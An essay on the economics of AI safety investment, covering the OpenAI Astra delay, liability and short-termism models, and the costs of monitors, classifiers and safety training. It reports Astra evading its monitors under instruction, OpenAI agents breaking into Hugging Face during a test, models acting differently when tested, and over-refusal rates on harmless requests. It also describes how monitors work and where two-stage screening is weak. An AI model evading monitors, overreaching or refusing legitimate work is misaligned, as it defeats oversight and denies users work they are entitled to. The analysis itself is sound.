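# Profit pressure and risky AI deployment: why firms cut safety, and the subsidies and rules meant to change that

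## Risky deployment, risk-aware methods and who pays for each

Companies that build or sell artificial intelligence (AI) decide how long to test a system before release, who may use it and how closely to monitor it afterwards. Caution in any of these decisions takes the company time and money, while much of the benefit goes to people who are not its customers. Economists and AI policy researchers therefore worry that profit-seeking firms will release some systems too early and check them too little. Their proposed remedies range from tax credits for safety work to agreements that hold every competitor to the same pace.

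OpenAI faced a choice of this kind in August 2026. On August 6, staff evaluating an unreleased model, Astra, concluded that they could not rule out "critical" hacking ability. The term comes from the company's Preparedness Framework, which ties safeguards to what a model can do. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a critical model as one that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only the goal.

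Although OpenAI could have continued towards release, it chose to pause internal work on Astra that fell short of stricter security rules, put automated monitors on all of Astra's agentic tasks, and arrange tests by government agencies and outside safety organisations. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes several weeks of delay to parts of the model's development and release, after which the company confirmed that Astra was critical and judged its safeguards sufficient. OpenAI released Astra on September 3. A limited set of organisations got it first, and paying ChatGPT users and developers were due to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI kept the strongest hacking functions for a small group of trusted testers.

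Delaying Astra was expensive, but outsiders can't calculate how much it cost. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that the release timing was already unclear, so there is no planned date from which to measure the delay. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week pause in some of the company's training, "great cost and delays" to research, and monitors that needed roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work they checked. It also warned customers that the new checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported OpenAI's view that Astra surpassed the best models of its competitor Anthropic, so each week of delay left some customers with a reason to buy from Anthropic.

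In OpenAI's tests of attempts to talk a model into giving forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the company's previous model. Because the two models differ, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra weeks. Some risk also remained at launch. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra could sometimes evade the monitors when testers instructed it to try.

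### Riskier choices and the methods that reduce risk

Riskier deployment, as the term applies here, means releasing or using a system earlier, more widely or with fewer safeguards than the firm could have chosen. The Astra case contains each version of it. OpenAI might have:

- released the model sooner;
- opened the hacking functions to every subscriber;
- settled for its first round of tests;
- run the model without the additional monitors.

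A firm can partly offset the danger of an early release by limiting access, and the danger of wide access by monitoring use well.

"Using" belongs in the definition because a system can do damage before anyone sells it. Shortly before the Astra decision, other OpenAI agents taking a hacking test, with no customer involved, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

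Risk-aware methods are the kinds of training, testing, monitoring and staged release that make harm less likely or less severe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists several dozen. More than 100 experts helped to prepare this review of the evidence, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. The main methods are listed below.

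| Method | What the developer does | Weakness or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | Runs set tests of what a model can do, including dangerous tasks | Some models can tell a test from real use and behave differently |
| Red-teaming | Has people or programs play the attacker and search for failures | Finding nothing does not prove that the risk is low |
| Audit | Opens the model or the company's procedures to formal review, by its own staff or outsiders | Outside audits of developers' safety policies follow no common standard |
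| Data curation | Removes harmful material from the training data | Filters make mistakes, and the datasets are enormous |
| Adversarial training | Attacks the model during training and teaches it to refuse | Attackers keep finding new tricks |
| Content filter | Screens requests and answers for harmful material | Takes extra computing power, and some attacks get through |
| Monitoring | Watches a system in use, sometimes including its written reasoning, and stops suspect activity | Misses some misuse and interrupts some honest work |
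| Sandboxing | Keeps an AI agent away from real networks and systems | The agent can do fewer useful things |
| Staged release | Gives a small group access first and widens it later | Everyone else waits, and so does their money |

No combination of these methods is fully reliable, so developers layer them and hope that one catches what another misses. They could always add another layer or test for another month, so deciding how much is enough is partly an economic question, and the answer depends on who is weighing the costs and benefits.

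### Who gains from caution

The break-in at Hugging Face is an example of an externality, a cost that a firm's decision imposes on others. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, explain the idea with cars. A 2018 recall covered more than 8,000 Volkswagens with a possible brake fault. Brake failure could have hurt the people inside, who had some say in the choice of car, as well as pedestrians and other drivers, who had none.

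Suppose a firm is considering one more month of testing. Let C be the safety cost, which is everything the firm gives up for the test, including money, computing power, usefulness, time and any lost lead (profit that passes to rivals because the firm releases later than they do). Let P be the private benefit, which is the loss the firm can expect to avoid through fewer departing customers, lawsuits and repairs. Let E be the expected harm to everyone else that the test would prevent. The social benefit is then P + E. A firm that looks only at profit runs the test if P is greater than C, but the test is worth running for society if P + E is greater than C. The firm therefore skips a worthwhile test when C lies between P and P + E.

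Firms don't always spend too little on precautions. Some precautions cost more than P + E, so skipping them is right for both the firm and society. Many others cost less than P alone, so the firm gains by taking them.

E also includes more than injured bystanders. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supply chain in which one company provides a language model and several competing downstream firms build products on it. The provider may invest too little in safety even to maximise the industry's total profit, because it isn't fully paid for the value its safety work creates. Competition generally pushes the downstream firms to invest more in safety than would maximise that profit. The shortfall may therefore be at the provider, whose choices affect every product built on its model.

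All this assumes that firms care only about profit. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote, make the same assumption but say they don't believe it. Many people who work at companies care whether their products hurt anyone. Askell and colleagues treat the purely profit-seeking firm as a worst case, reasoning that other motives will rarely make a company more careless.

The firm also pays C now, while the lawsuits and lost customers that make up P may be years away. A discount rate is the yearly percentage by which a decision-maker marks down future money. A $100 million loss ten years away counts as about $39 million today at a rate of 10%, and about $7 million at 30%. A high rate can be reasonable, for instance in a start-up that may not survive two years. Short-termism means that managers give near-term profits more weight than the firm's own long-run value justifies.

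It is hard to tell from outside how many AI companies undervalue the long-term returns on safety, but safety and ethics staff inside firms seem to run into the problem. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of research on such staff, finds that many of them win over their leadership chiefly by arguing from long-term returns: customer trust, reputation and less legal trouble later. They would presumably have less need to make this argument if executives already gave those returns their full weight.

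Safety research is also likely to be underfunded because its results are close to a public good, meaning that one person can use them without leaving less for others, and the maker canneasily shut anyone out. OpenAI paid to design its new monitoring system, published an outline of it, and promised more detail. Anthropic's engineers can read the outline for free. The economist Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that private investors put less into ideas than society would prefer because others can copy them. *Position* (2025), which proposes requiring leading labs to publish small versions of their models, applies this argument to AI. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, likewise expects AI companies to underfund safety research because the costs come up front and much of the benefit goes to rivals. As one response, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety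 Risks* (2025) proposes that labs do some of the research together.

The argument applies much better to research than to routine work. A month spent red-teaming Astra mostly yields knowledge about Astra, and computing power used to monitor it protects nobody from a rival's model. A policy that pays for discoveries might not increase this routine work.

### Harms that customers notice and harms they don't

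The size of P, treated so far as a single number, depends heavily on the kind of harm. When a chatbot invents a court case or a coding agent deletes the wrong files, a paying customer finds out quickly and complains or leaves. These failures happen often enough for the firm to count them and see whether a fix has worked. P is large for such failures, and the firm can estimate it fairly well.

There is no track record from which to estimate the odds of an AI-assisted attack that shuts down a region's hospitals. Most of the victims would have had no dealings with the company that deployed the AI. The damage might exceed everything the company owns, and limited liability would spare its shareholders the rest. Experience is also misleading. If a disaster has a one-in-a-hundred chance each year, a firm that ignores it completely still has about a 90% chance of ten years without one, during which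 its accounts will look better than those of a more careful competitor.

Trout sorts accidents by whether they hurt the firm's customers or outsiders, and by whether they are frequent and small or rare and catastrophic. Trout argues that market pressure already works alongside the law for small accidents and those that hurt customers, but that it disciplines firms too little for catastrophes that strike outsiders, where psychological biases are also strongest. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which would benefit from the paper's main proposal, compulsory insurance against catastrophic AI risks. The other half of the argument, that insurers have little to add on everyday product failures, does little to serve that interest. However, it rests partly on a lack of evidence of a problem, which is weaker support than evidence that there is no problem.

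Frequent harm doesn't by itself give a firm a financial reason to prevent it. People often use AI systems, in plain view, to make sexual images of others without their consent. Yet the victim is seldom the customer, and the customer got what he asked for. The firm's incentive seems to depend on whether the person harmed can take money away from it and knows enough to do so. Askell and colleagues stress the second condition. Buyers reward safety if they can judge it, either before they buy or by watching what goes wrong afterwards, but they can't inspect a complex AI model any more than a passenger can inspect aviation software.

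*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* reports a small case in which work on making AI systems explain their outputs gained support inside companies once staff could point to customers who wanted it. The Astra safeguards had no such advantage, because customers notice at once when a false alarm stops their task halfway but don't credit OpenAI for attacks that never took place.

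Because of this difference, a subsidy for work that customers already reward may add very little, and a rule written for everyday errors may do nothing about a catastrophe.

### Market failure and the evidence for it

A market failure occurs when firms pursuing their own profit leave society worse off than it could be. Bengio and colleagues apply the term to AI for several reasons. Companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and many AI harms fall on third parties. A developer that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to a less cautious one. The law is also unsettled. A harm can be hard to tie to a particular design choice, and responsibility is spread across the company that trained the model, the one that built the application, the organisation that deployed it and the user.

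They argue only that market dynamics "may" create a mismatch between company incentives and the level of safety that would be best for society, and they don't estimate how large the shortfall is.

Researchers know little about how well risk-aware methods reduce harm in real use, partly because incident reporting and monitoring are lacking. Several platforms do take reports of AI incidents, and a California law, SB 53, sets reporting requirements for developers, but such rules are too new to judge their effect. Researchers also know little about how to get firms to adopt the methods. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but Bengio and colleagues find limited evidence on whether these work over the long term, and a study they cite found that firms fulfilled earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. Because the methods' effectiveness is uncertain, a government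 could get every company to adopt one and later find that it did little.

Since that review appeared in February 2026, however, companies have sometimes given up time for safety when no law obliged them to. After delaying Astra, OpenAI held back the next version on September 28 because it "didn't quite meet the bar", as Beaumont (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. Two months later Anthropic put off training its newest model by at least six weeks, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. It is less clear how far to rely on such voluntary delays. OpenAI's followed a break-in that its own agents had carried out, and the company was applying its own rules, which it could rewrite. Anthropic had rewritten its rules in February, withdrawing an earlier commitment to pause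 training if a model outran the company's ability to control it. Its reason was that pausing while others pressed on could leave the world less safe.

### The instruments

Proposals for changing the firm's choice fall into four groups, each aimed at a different part of the comparison between P, E and C.

- Subsidies and tax credits put public money towards C, and public purchasing raises P by steering government contracts to careful sellers.
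- Mandatory standards and audits take the decision partly out of the firm's hands, as Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged in November when he called for compulsory testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders, Ortutay reported.
- Liability and insurance turn some of E into P, because the firm has to compensate the people it harms or pay an insurer a premium that ideally rises with the danger.
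- Agreements that bind all rivals reduce the lost lead within C, and so address the fear that *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) identifies as an obstacle to slowing down: that if one firm holds back, a competitor will press ahead.

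## Why a firm's own accounts favour more risk than society would choose

Even an AI company with no rivals, and so no lead to lose by delaying, can profit from risks that leave society worse off. This is because it pays the full cost of a precaution but may pay for only part of the harm from an accident.

### The adoption condition

Let p₀ be the yearly chance of an accident without some risk-aware method, and p₁ the chance with it. Let L be the loss that the firm itself would bear if the accident happened, and C the safety cost. A firm that maximises profit adopts the method if

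(p₀ − p₁) × L ≥ C.

The left-hand side is the private benefit, P. The test for society is the same, but with L replaced by H, the harm to everyone including the firm.

In an invented example that later sections return to, monitoring costs a company $40 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $20 billion accident from 0.5% to 0.2%. That reduction of 0.3 percentage points is worth an expected $60 million a year to society (0.3% of $20 billion), which is more than the monitoring costs. But the firm can lose at most $5 billion, which is everything its owners have in it. Its own expected benefit is therefore only $15 million (0.3% of $5 billion), so it declines to monitor. It would need at least $13.3 billion at stake for the monitoring to pay for itself.

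The same gap distorts the decision to release a product. Suppose the unmonitored product would earn the firm $60 million a year and, for simplicity, benefit nobody else. The expected harm is 0.5% of $20 billion, or $100 million, so society would be better off without the product. The firm counts only 0.5% of $5 billion, or $25 million, so it releases the product. Even with monitoring, the product would be a net loss to society, because the monitoring and the remaining expected harm cost $40 million each, or $80 million in total.

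Real firms don't know the probabilities anywhere near this precisely. If the monitoring cut the risk by only 0.1 percentage points, it would save society an expected $20 million but cost $40 million, and the firm would be right to refuse. An outsider who sees a company turn down a safety measure therefore can't tell whether the company is ignoring other people's losses or doubts that the measure works.

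### Firms that can't pay for an accident

The reasoning behind the $5 billion limit comes from *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986). "Judgment proof" describes someone who can't pay everything a court orders. A person with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm loses only $30,000, so the other $70,000 does nothing to deter him. In Shavell's business example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage, then spend too little on making it safe.

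In Shavell's model, a possible injurer chooses how much to spend on care, x. More care lowers the chance of an accident, p(x), but each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before. If an accident causes harm H, the best amount for society minimises x + p(x)H, the cost of care plus the expected harm. An injurer who must pay for any harm but has assets y smaller than H, and who cares only about the average outcome, will instead minimise x + p(x)y, so he spends less on care. Shavell proved that injurers with very low assets take no care at all, and that beyond some point care rises with assets.

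The result also depends on the legal rule. Under strict liability the firm pays for any harm it causes, so even with the monitoring its $5 billion is exposed to a 0.2% risk. Under a negligence rule it pays only if it was careless. If courts accept the monitoring as sufficient care, buying it removes the whole 0.5% exposure, which makes it worth $25 million to the firm rather than $15 million. The amount a firm must have at stake before the monitoring is worth buying then falls from $13.3 billion to $8 billion. The firm in the example has only $5 billion at stake, so it would still not buy the monitoring. The lower threshold also assumes that courts can judge afterwards how much care was enough.

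Economists have found one case in which a firm that can't pay might be too careful. Victims can't collect money the firm has already spent on safety, so a firm likely to go bankrupt buys precautions partly at its victims' expense. In *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* (2006), Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest argue that this can't make a firm too careful if the precaution only limits the damage, but it might if the precaution lowers the chance of an accident. The effect is tiny for rare disasters. In the example, it is worth 0.2% of $40 million, or $80,000 a year, against a shortfall of $25 million.

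Trout asked in 2025 whether AI companies could pay a $20 billion liability, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, but several start-ups plausibly could not. Mistral was worth about $6 billion and Imbue about $1 billion, and much of what such companies own would be hard to sell in a bankruptcy. Their engineers can also leave for competitors, since Californian law doesn't enforce non-compete agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic were harder to judge, because investors might have either rescued or abandoned them.

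Those figures are now badly out of date. Anthropic was then worth about $60 billion, but it ended its first day on the stock market in November 2026 worth $1.75 trillion, according to Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*. *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (NPR, 2026) reports that the company raised $81.3 billion from the public offering and $26 billion from a private sale of shares. It could probably now pay a $20 billion bill. The invented firm better represents a smaller developer, or a firm building on someone else's model. For the largest companies the limit matters only for much bigger accidents, although most of their value rests on future profits and could shrink quickly after a disaster.

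Trout had earlier treated firms' inability to pay for the harm they cause as the industry's main problem, and was surprised to conclude that other distortions mattered more. This conclusion rests partly on a thought experiment in which OpenAI and xAI have to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident. Trout thinks the heads of the two companies would not behave much differently. This is an intuition about two people, but it is a fair challenge to anyone who explains risky AI deployment by firms' inability to pay alone.

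Other things besides bankruptcy can make L smaller than H. Victims may be unable to prove which system hurt them. Governments also find it hard to promise that they won't rescue an important industry or compensate the victims of a disaster. Trout calls the resulting carelessness "charity hazard". So even a company rich enough to pay for an accident may not expect to have to pay for it.

### Shareholders who gain from a gamble

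Shavell's injurer is one person with a single set of assets, and Shavell (2005) noted that many, but not all, of the conclusions should apply to firms. A company has shareholders, lenders and managers, who can want different things.

Shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose only what they invested. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Agency costs and the theory of the firm*, showed how this can give owners a reason to take more risk when much of the company's money is borrowed. In their example, an entrepreneur puts in $10,000 and wants to borrow $100 million. With that loan, he would favour projects with a small chance of an enormous payoff. They compare this to playing poker on borrowed money, because he would keep most of the winnings and his lenders would bear most of the losses.

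Suppose a firm owes $100 million and must choose between two projects that cost the same. The safe project will return $110 million. The risky one is equally likely to return $180 million or $20 million, an average of $100 million.

| | Safe project | Risky project, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Lenders receive | $100 million | $60 million |
| Shareholders receive | $10 million | $40 million |
| Total | $110 million | $100 million |

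Shareholders prefer the risky project even though it destroys $10 million of value, because it shifts $40 million from the lenders to them. Jensen and Meckling point out that shares in an indebted company work like a call option, which is a right to buy something at a fixed price. The holder profits if the price soars and can ignore the option if the price collapses, so bigger price swings make the option more valuable.

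Lenders who see this coming pay less for the company's bonds or attach conditions to them. The owners then bear the cost of their own incentive to take risks, so they have a reason to accept limits and disclose their finances. This is the main reason not to worry too much about ordinary corporate debt. It doesn't protect the victims of an AI accident, who are in effect lending to the company without having agreed to and so can't charge more for the risk.

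The more an AI company borrows, the more the lending side of the theory applies to it. Anthropic has just raised over $100 billion by selling shares, and those shareholders will bear the first losses if its projects fail. It therefore has less reason to gamble at its lenders' expense than a company that borrows most of what it spends. The accident side applies to either company if an accident could cause more harm than the company is worth.

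Limited liability also has benefits. Jensen and Meckling note that without it, every shareholder in a large company would need to track the other shareholders' wealth. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes housing AI agents in limited-liability corporations, compares the protection to a subsidy for entrepreneurship and notes that the law can still hold owners liable in some cases. This subsidy is a problem for AI safety because it is largest where the possible harm most exceeds the company's assets.

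### What a valuable company stands to lose

A successful company also has future profits to protect. For a firm worth $1.75 trillion, the monitoring in the earlier example pays if an accident would cut the firm's value by $13.3 billion, or less than 0.8%. Investors might well react that strongly even if no victim ever won a lawsuit.

Reputation gives a company one reason to invest in safety. Askell and colleagues argue that a company expecting to deal with the same customers and regulators for many years should take responsible development seriously, but they also cite evidence that the link between safety failures and lost reputation is more complicated than this suggests. Concern for reputation also protects people only from harms that outsiders trace to the company. A widely reported accident that hurts nobody could cost shareholders more than a serious one that nobody connects to the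 firm.

Whether the fear of losing future profits makes a firm careful also depends on what is most likely to ruin it. Trout describes a 2017 model by the economists Evans and Gilpatric in which a firm can fail from an accident or from low earnings. If accidents are the greater threat, the firm may take even more care than society needs, but if low earnings are, it takes less care than its limited assets alone would suggest, because each dollar spent on safety makes failure more likely.

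Anthropic was not yet profitable when it went public, according to *Anthropic is public, now comes the hard part* (Phillips, 2026). Its new money should still keep it well away from immediate failure. A start-up with four months of cash left and a product to launch has much more reason to skip testing.

### When the harm comes later

Now suppose that this year's monitoring prevents an accident five years from now instead of this year, perhaps by catching a flaw before attackers learn to exploit it. At a discount rate of 15%, the firm's $15 million benefit shrinks to $15 million ÷ 1.15⁵, or about $7.5 million today. At a rate of 3%, society's $60 million benefit is worth about $52 million. The delay halves the firm's already weak incentive to pay for monitoring, while society's benefit falls by only about 14%.

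A rate of 15% may be sensible if investors could earn that much on equally risky investments elsewhere. But some evidence suggests that firms demand higher returns than their investors require. *Are US Firms and Markets Becoming more short term oriented* cites a 1995 survey by Poterba and Summers, in which companies demanded higher returns from new projects than their cost of capital seemed to justify. It also cites Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), who found that firms passed up profitable investments to meet earnings targets. Both studies predate today's AI companies.

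*Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein 1989) explains why managers would sacrifice good investments to raise current earnings even when everyone is rational. Investors use this year's earnings to forecast later ones, and managers care to some extent about today's share price. A manager can raise this year's earnings by cutting spending that would have paid off next year, although the company loses more later than it gains now. Investors can't see the cuts, but they know managers have this temptation, so they assume that reported earnings are inflated and discount them. If only one manager reported honest earnings, investors would discount those too and conclude that his business was weak. Managers therefore keep making the cuts, and their companies lose good investments, even though investors aren't misled.

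Let r be the return investors require, π the weight a manager puts on today's share price (from 0 to 1), and α the amount by which investors raise their forecast of future yearly earnings when current earnings rise by a dollar. Stein's result can be written in terms of h, the return that a hidden investment must offer before the manager will make it:

1 + h = (1 + r) ÷ (1 − π) × (1 + πα ÷ r).

If the manager puts no weight on the share price (π = 0), the return the manager requires, h, equals the discount rate, r, and the manager chooses well. With r at 10%, α at 0.2 and π at only 5%, h rises to about 27%. Even this small concern for the share price can rule out worthwhile spending that would return between 10% and 27%.

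Stein's argument applies only to spending that outsiders can't identify. Investors can easily see a new data centre, but an extra month of red-teaming is mostly hidden in salaries and computing bills, so it is the kind of spending Stein's managers would cut. A publicly announced pause is different, because investors can see why revenue is late. If Stein is right, firms are more likely to cut unpublicised safety work than safety work they announce.

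Young companies partly escape the trap, because their current earnings are a poor guide to their future. Setting α to zero in the calculation above lowers h from 27% to about 16%. Stein quotes a joke among analysts of high-tech start-ups: "We don't worry about current earnings—until they turn positive." Anthropic looks like such a start-up. Its losses were growing as its quarterly revenue reached $17 billion (Deutscher 2026, *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*). Weeks later, investors valued it at over a trillion dollars, a price plainly not based on this year's profit.

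I would be premature to call such a company safe from the problem, however.

When investors judge a firm by its sales growth, managers have a reason to inflate that growth, for example by launching products before the tests are finished. Stein expected more pressure on companies that need to keep selling new shares. Phillips reports that Anthropic's shareholders will be watching its progress towards no longer needing constant new capital.

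Other economists doubted that the stock market makes managers short-sighted. Michael Jensen cited evidence that share prices tend to rise when companies announce new investments. Stein replied that this proves little, because short-sighted managers would approve only projects that clear an unreasonably high bar, and those are especially good news for investors. Jensen also saw investor pressure as useful discipline for managers who waste money on favourite projects. Safety spending can be wasteful too, and company accounts rarely show which spending was. Stein admitted that this makes his theory hard to test.

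Managers may neglect the risk of rare accidents even if they ignore the share price. Trout quotes the sociologist John Downer's observation that managers hold their posts for only a few years, so it is hard to hold them accountable for preventing very rare accidents. On the invented figures, a manager who stays four years and never buys the monitoring has about a 98% chance of leaving before anything goes wrong.

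Founders who keep control and don't plan to sell their shares have less reason to worry about this quarter's price, so π should be lower for them. Dario Amodei, one of Anthropic's founders, said on the day of its stock market debut that the company could drive at 200 miles per hour but might choose 90 while it worked out how to do so safely, Huamani reported. But secure control lets an overconfident founder ignore worried investors as easily as greedy ones, and Trout thinks overconfidence is common in young industries full of start-ups.

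### Patient firms that still decline

Short-termism and costs that fall on others are separate problems, and the example can show the effect of each alone. The table shows how much preventing the accident five years from now is worth to the firm today. The monitoring still costs $40 million.

| | Discount rate of 3% | Discount rate of 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Firm would bear $5 billion | $12.9 million: declines | $7.5 million: declines |
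| Firm would bear all $20 billion | $51.8 million: adopts | $29.8 million: declines |

A firm that would bear the whole loss buys the monitoring at any discount rate below about 8.4%. If its investors require 15%, refusing is a sound decision for them rather than short-termism, even though society loses by it. If they require only 6% but the managers apply 15%, refusing is short-termism and costs the shareholders about $5 million.

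The firm with $5 billion at stake declines the monitoring at a discount rate of 15%, 3% or even zero, because monitoring costs $40 million and reduces the firm's expected loss by only $15 million. Making managers more far-sighted, for example by tying their pay to the share price ten years from now, wouldn't change the decision. They would serve the shareholders better, but the shareholders don't want the monitoring either. Liability law could change the shareholders' minds only by raising the loss they would bear.

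## What risk-aware training and monitoring cost a firm

Cheaper monitoring can also change a firm's decision. The company in the invented example turned down monitoring because it would cost $40 million a year and save an expected $15 million. If engineers could do the same job for $14 million, the company would buy it without a new law or subsidy.

Making a model safer takes computing power each time someone uses it, as well as staff, data and time. The model also refuses some harmless requests, and the developer gives up some of the model's abilities. Companies publish figures for the computing power much more readily than for the time.

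### Computing power at every use

Many AI companies run a classifier alongside their main model. This is a smaller program that reads requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's first version added 23.7% to computing costs, while its replacement adds about 1%.

The saving comes from checking in two stages. As a language model writes, it produces intermediate results, called activations, that it normally discards. A small program called a probe can check them for signs of trouble with very little extra computation, because the main model has already produced them. Anthropic's probe screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. A false alarm at the first stage therefore uses a little more computing power but doesn't affect the customer.

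Google DeepMind uses probes to protect its Gemini models. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) note in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that using an equally capable second model as a monitor could double running costs. They tested a system that used a language model only when the probe's result was uncertain. This combination did better than the language model alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost.

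*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026), from another developer, Reflection AI, reports that a probe cut the amount of text the company's model could produce by only 0.6% with 64 people using it at once. That figure excludes the extra chip the probe ran on, so the full overhead depends on how many chips the model needed.

The overhead of OpenAI's monitors for Astra is far higher, at about 20%. OpenAI has since extended this monitoring to every task in which a customer's copy of Astra uses tools, "with significant compute cost". The 1% and 20% figures are probably for different jobs. Deciding whether an agent has strayed from its instructions during a long task is presumably harder than spotting a request for help with a chemical weapon.

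*Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, points out that two-stage screening has a drawback because the stronger classifier checks only what the cheap one flags.

A firm that can't build a probe can ask the model to check its own answers. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) tested a guardrail that does this by calling the model up to four times per request. Running a model with the guardrail typically cost 1.1 to 2.3 times as much as running it unguarded, which on one small model was less than a tenth of a cent per request. A second guardrail cost even less to run, but under one set of test conditions it refused at least 76% of harmless requests, a drawback that computing costs don't include.

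If the hypothetical firm could cut its monitoring costs from $40 million to about $1.7 million, the same proportion as Anthropic's cut, it would buy the monitoring even though it still ignored most of the harm to outsiders.

### Harmless requests that the model refuses

Anthropic's first classifiers raised the refusal rate on harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. The new ones refused 0.05% of such requests in a month of real use. Someone who sends 50 harmless requests every working day would get about one extra refusal a week with the first classifiers and one every eight weeks with the new ones.

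These averages are a poor guide to what people in sensitive fields experience. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested three of Anthropic's models on screening genetic sequences, some of which coded for toxins. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 37.6% of the harmless sequences and 83% of the toxin sequences, while Claude Opus 4.8 refused 6.6% and 76%. Sonnet's many extra refusals of harmless sequences therefore came with only a small increase in refusals of toxin sequences. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused almost no sequences of either kind.

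A developer may be able to reduce wrongful refusals by changing how it trains a model, but making the model larger won't necessarily help. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) tested a range of models on questions about culture in 16 countries. Those trained to follow instructions refused 23.9% of the sensitive questions and 12.4% of the benign ones. Among the 17 models of known size, the gap between these refusal rates had no clear relationship with size, but it did with the training method.

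None of these studies measures how many customers left. A biologist who runs into refusals in more than a third of her work has good reason to try a competitor, but someone who sees one every two months probably doesn't. The cost to the firm therefore depends on how much of its revenue comes from people like the biologist.

### Abilities given up, and the alignment tax

In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot published an unusually direct measurement of capability given up for safety. It was about to let anyone download its model Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it could not recall afterward. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company first removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data. On Moonshot's own test of hacking skill, the released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained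 without the cuts. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) adds that Moonshot made the cuts at two stages of training and kept general coding tasks in both.

Most of that 9.5-point drop is the benefit Moonshot wanted. The cost is whatever legitimate customers, such as companies looking for security flaws in their own software, would have paid for the missing skill. Moonshot reported a score of 85.7% on the same test for a competing open model from DeepSeek, so the cuts put Kimi behind a rival it had led.

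Kimi remained strong at ordinary work, scoring 65.7% on a test of coding agents, close to the 66.4% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. But the comparison with and without the cuts covers only hacking, so it is unclear whether they weakened Kimi's general coding. The safety gain was also fairly modest, since Kimi's predecessor had solved just 33.3% of the hacking tasks.

Researchers call this sort of loss an alignment tax or safety tax. markovial and Dakara define it as the extra cost of ensuring that an AI system is aligned, meaning roughly that it does what people intend, compared with building an unaligned one. This includes developers' time, computing power and lost performance as well as money. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the term to a 2019 talk by the researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's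 entry *alignment tax*, Christiano saw two ways to deal with the tax: get developers to pay it, or find methods that reduce it.

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) gives a narrower definition that researchers can measure:

alignment tax = score before safety training − score after it,

where the score comes from tests of general ability. A model that falls from 80 to 78 has paid a tax of two points. One that rises from 80 to 81 has paid a tax of minus one, and its developer has gained from the safety training.

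Whether safety training seems to make a model less useful depends on what the tests measure. On deliberately difficult prompts, 8.3% of Kimi K3.1 Pro's claims were false, compared with 23.4% for its predecessor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as an earlier OpenAI model. Customers want both improvements as much as safety researchers do, but a test that didn't measure false claims or disobedience by agents would miss them. These comparisons don't prove that safety training made the models more useful, because the newer models differed from the older ones in many other ways.

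Studies that isolate safety training report different amounts of "safety tax", the loss of ability it causes in a model. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites 2025 work in which safety training damaged the step-by-step reasoning of reasoning models. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), researchers added artificial documents to the ordinary training data early on and saw only a marginal effect on general abilities. They expect developers to adopt methods more readily when the safety tax is low. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that improving one must reduce the other.

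This seems right, because the tax depends heavily on the kind of harm. It should be near zero or negative when the failure also annoys customers, as invented facts do. It will usually be positive when the dangerous skill and the useful one are nearly the same, as in hacking. Tsoy assumes that more safety data never makes a model less useful, since the firm has already chosen the balance it wants and the data only helps the firm reach it. But Tsoy's model covers everyday errors such as toxic remarks and unqualified advice, and leaves out catastrophes.

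### Staff, data and the disadvantage of being small

Anthropic's testers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to break its new classifiers. At an assumed $200 an hour, that time would cost more than $340,000. Alfano and colleagues trained their probe on over a million labelled pieces of AI agents' work, some of it from outside suppliers.

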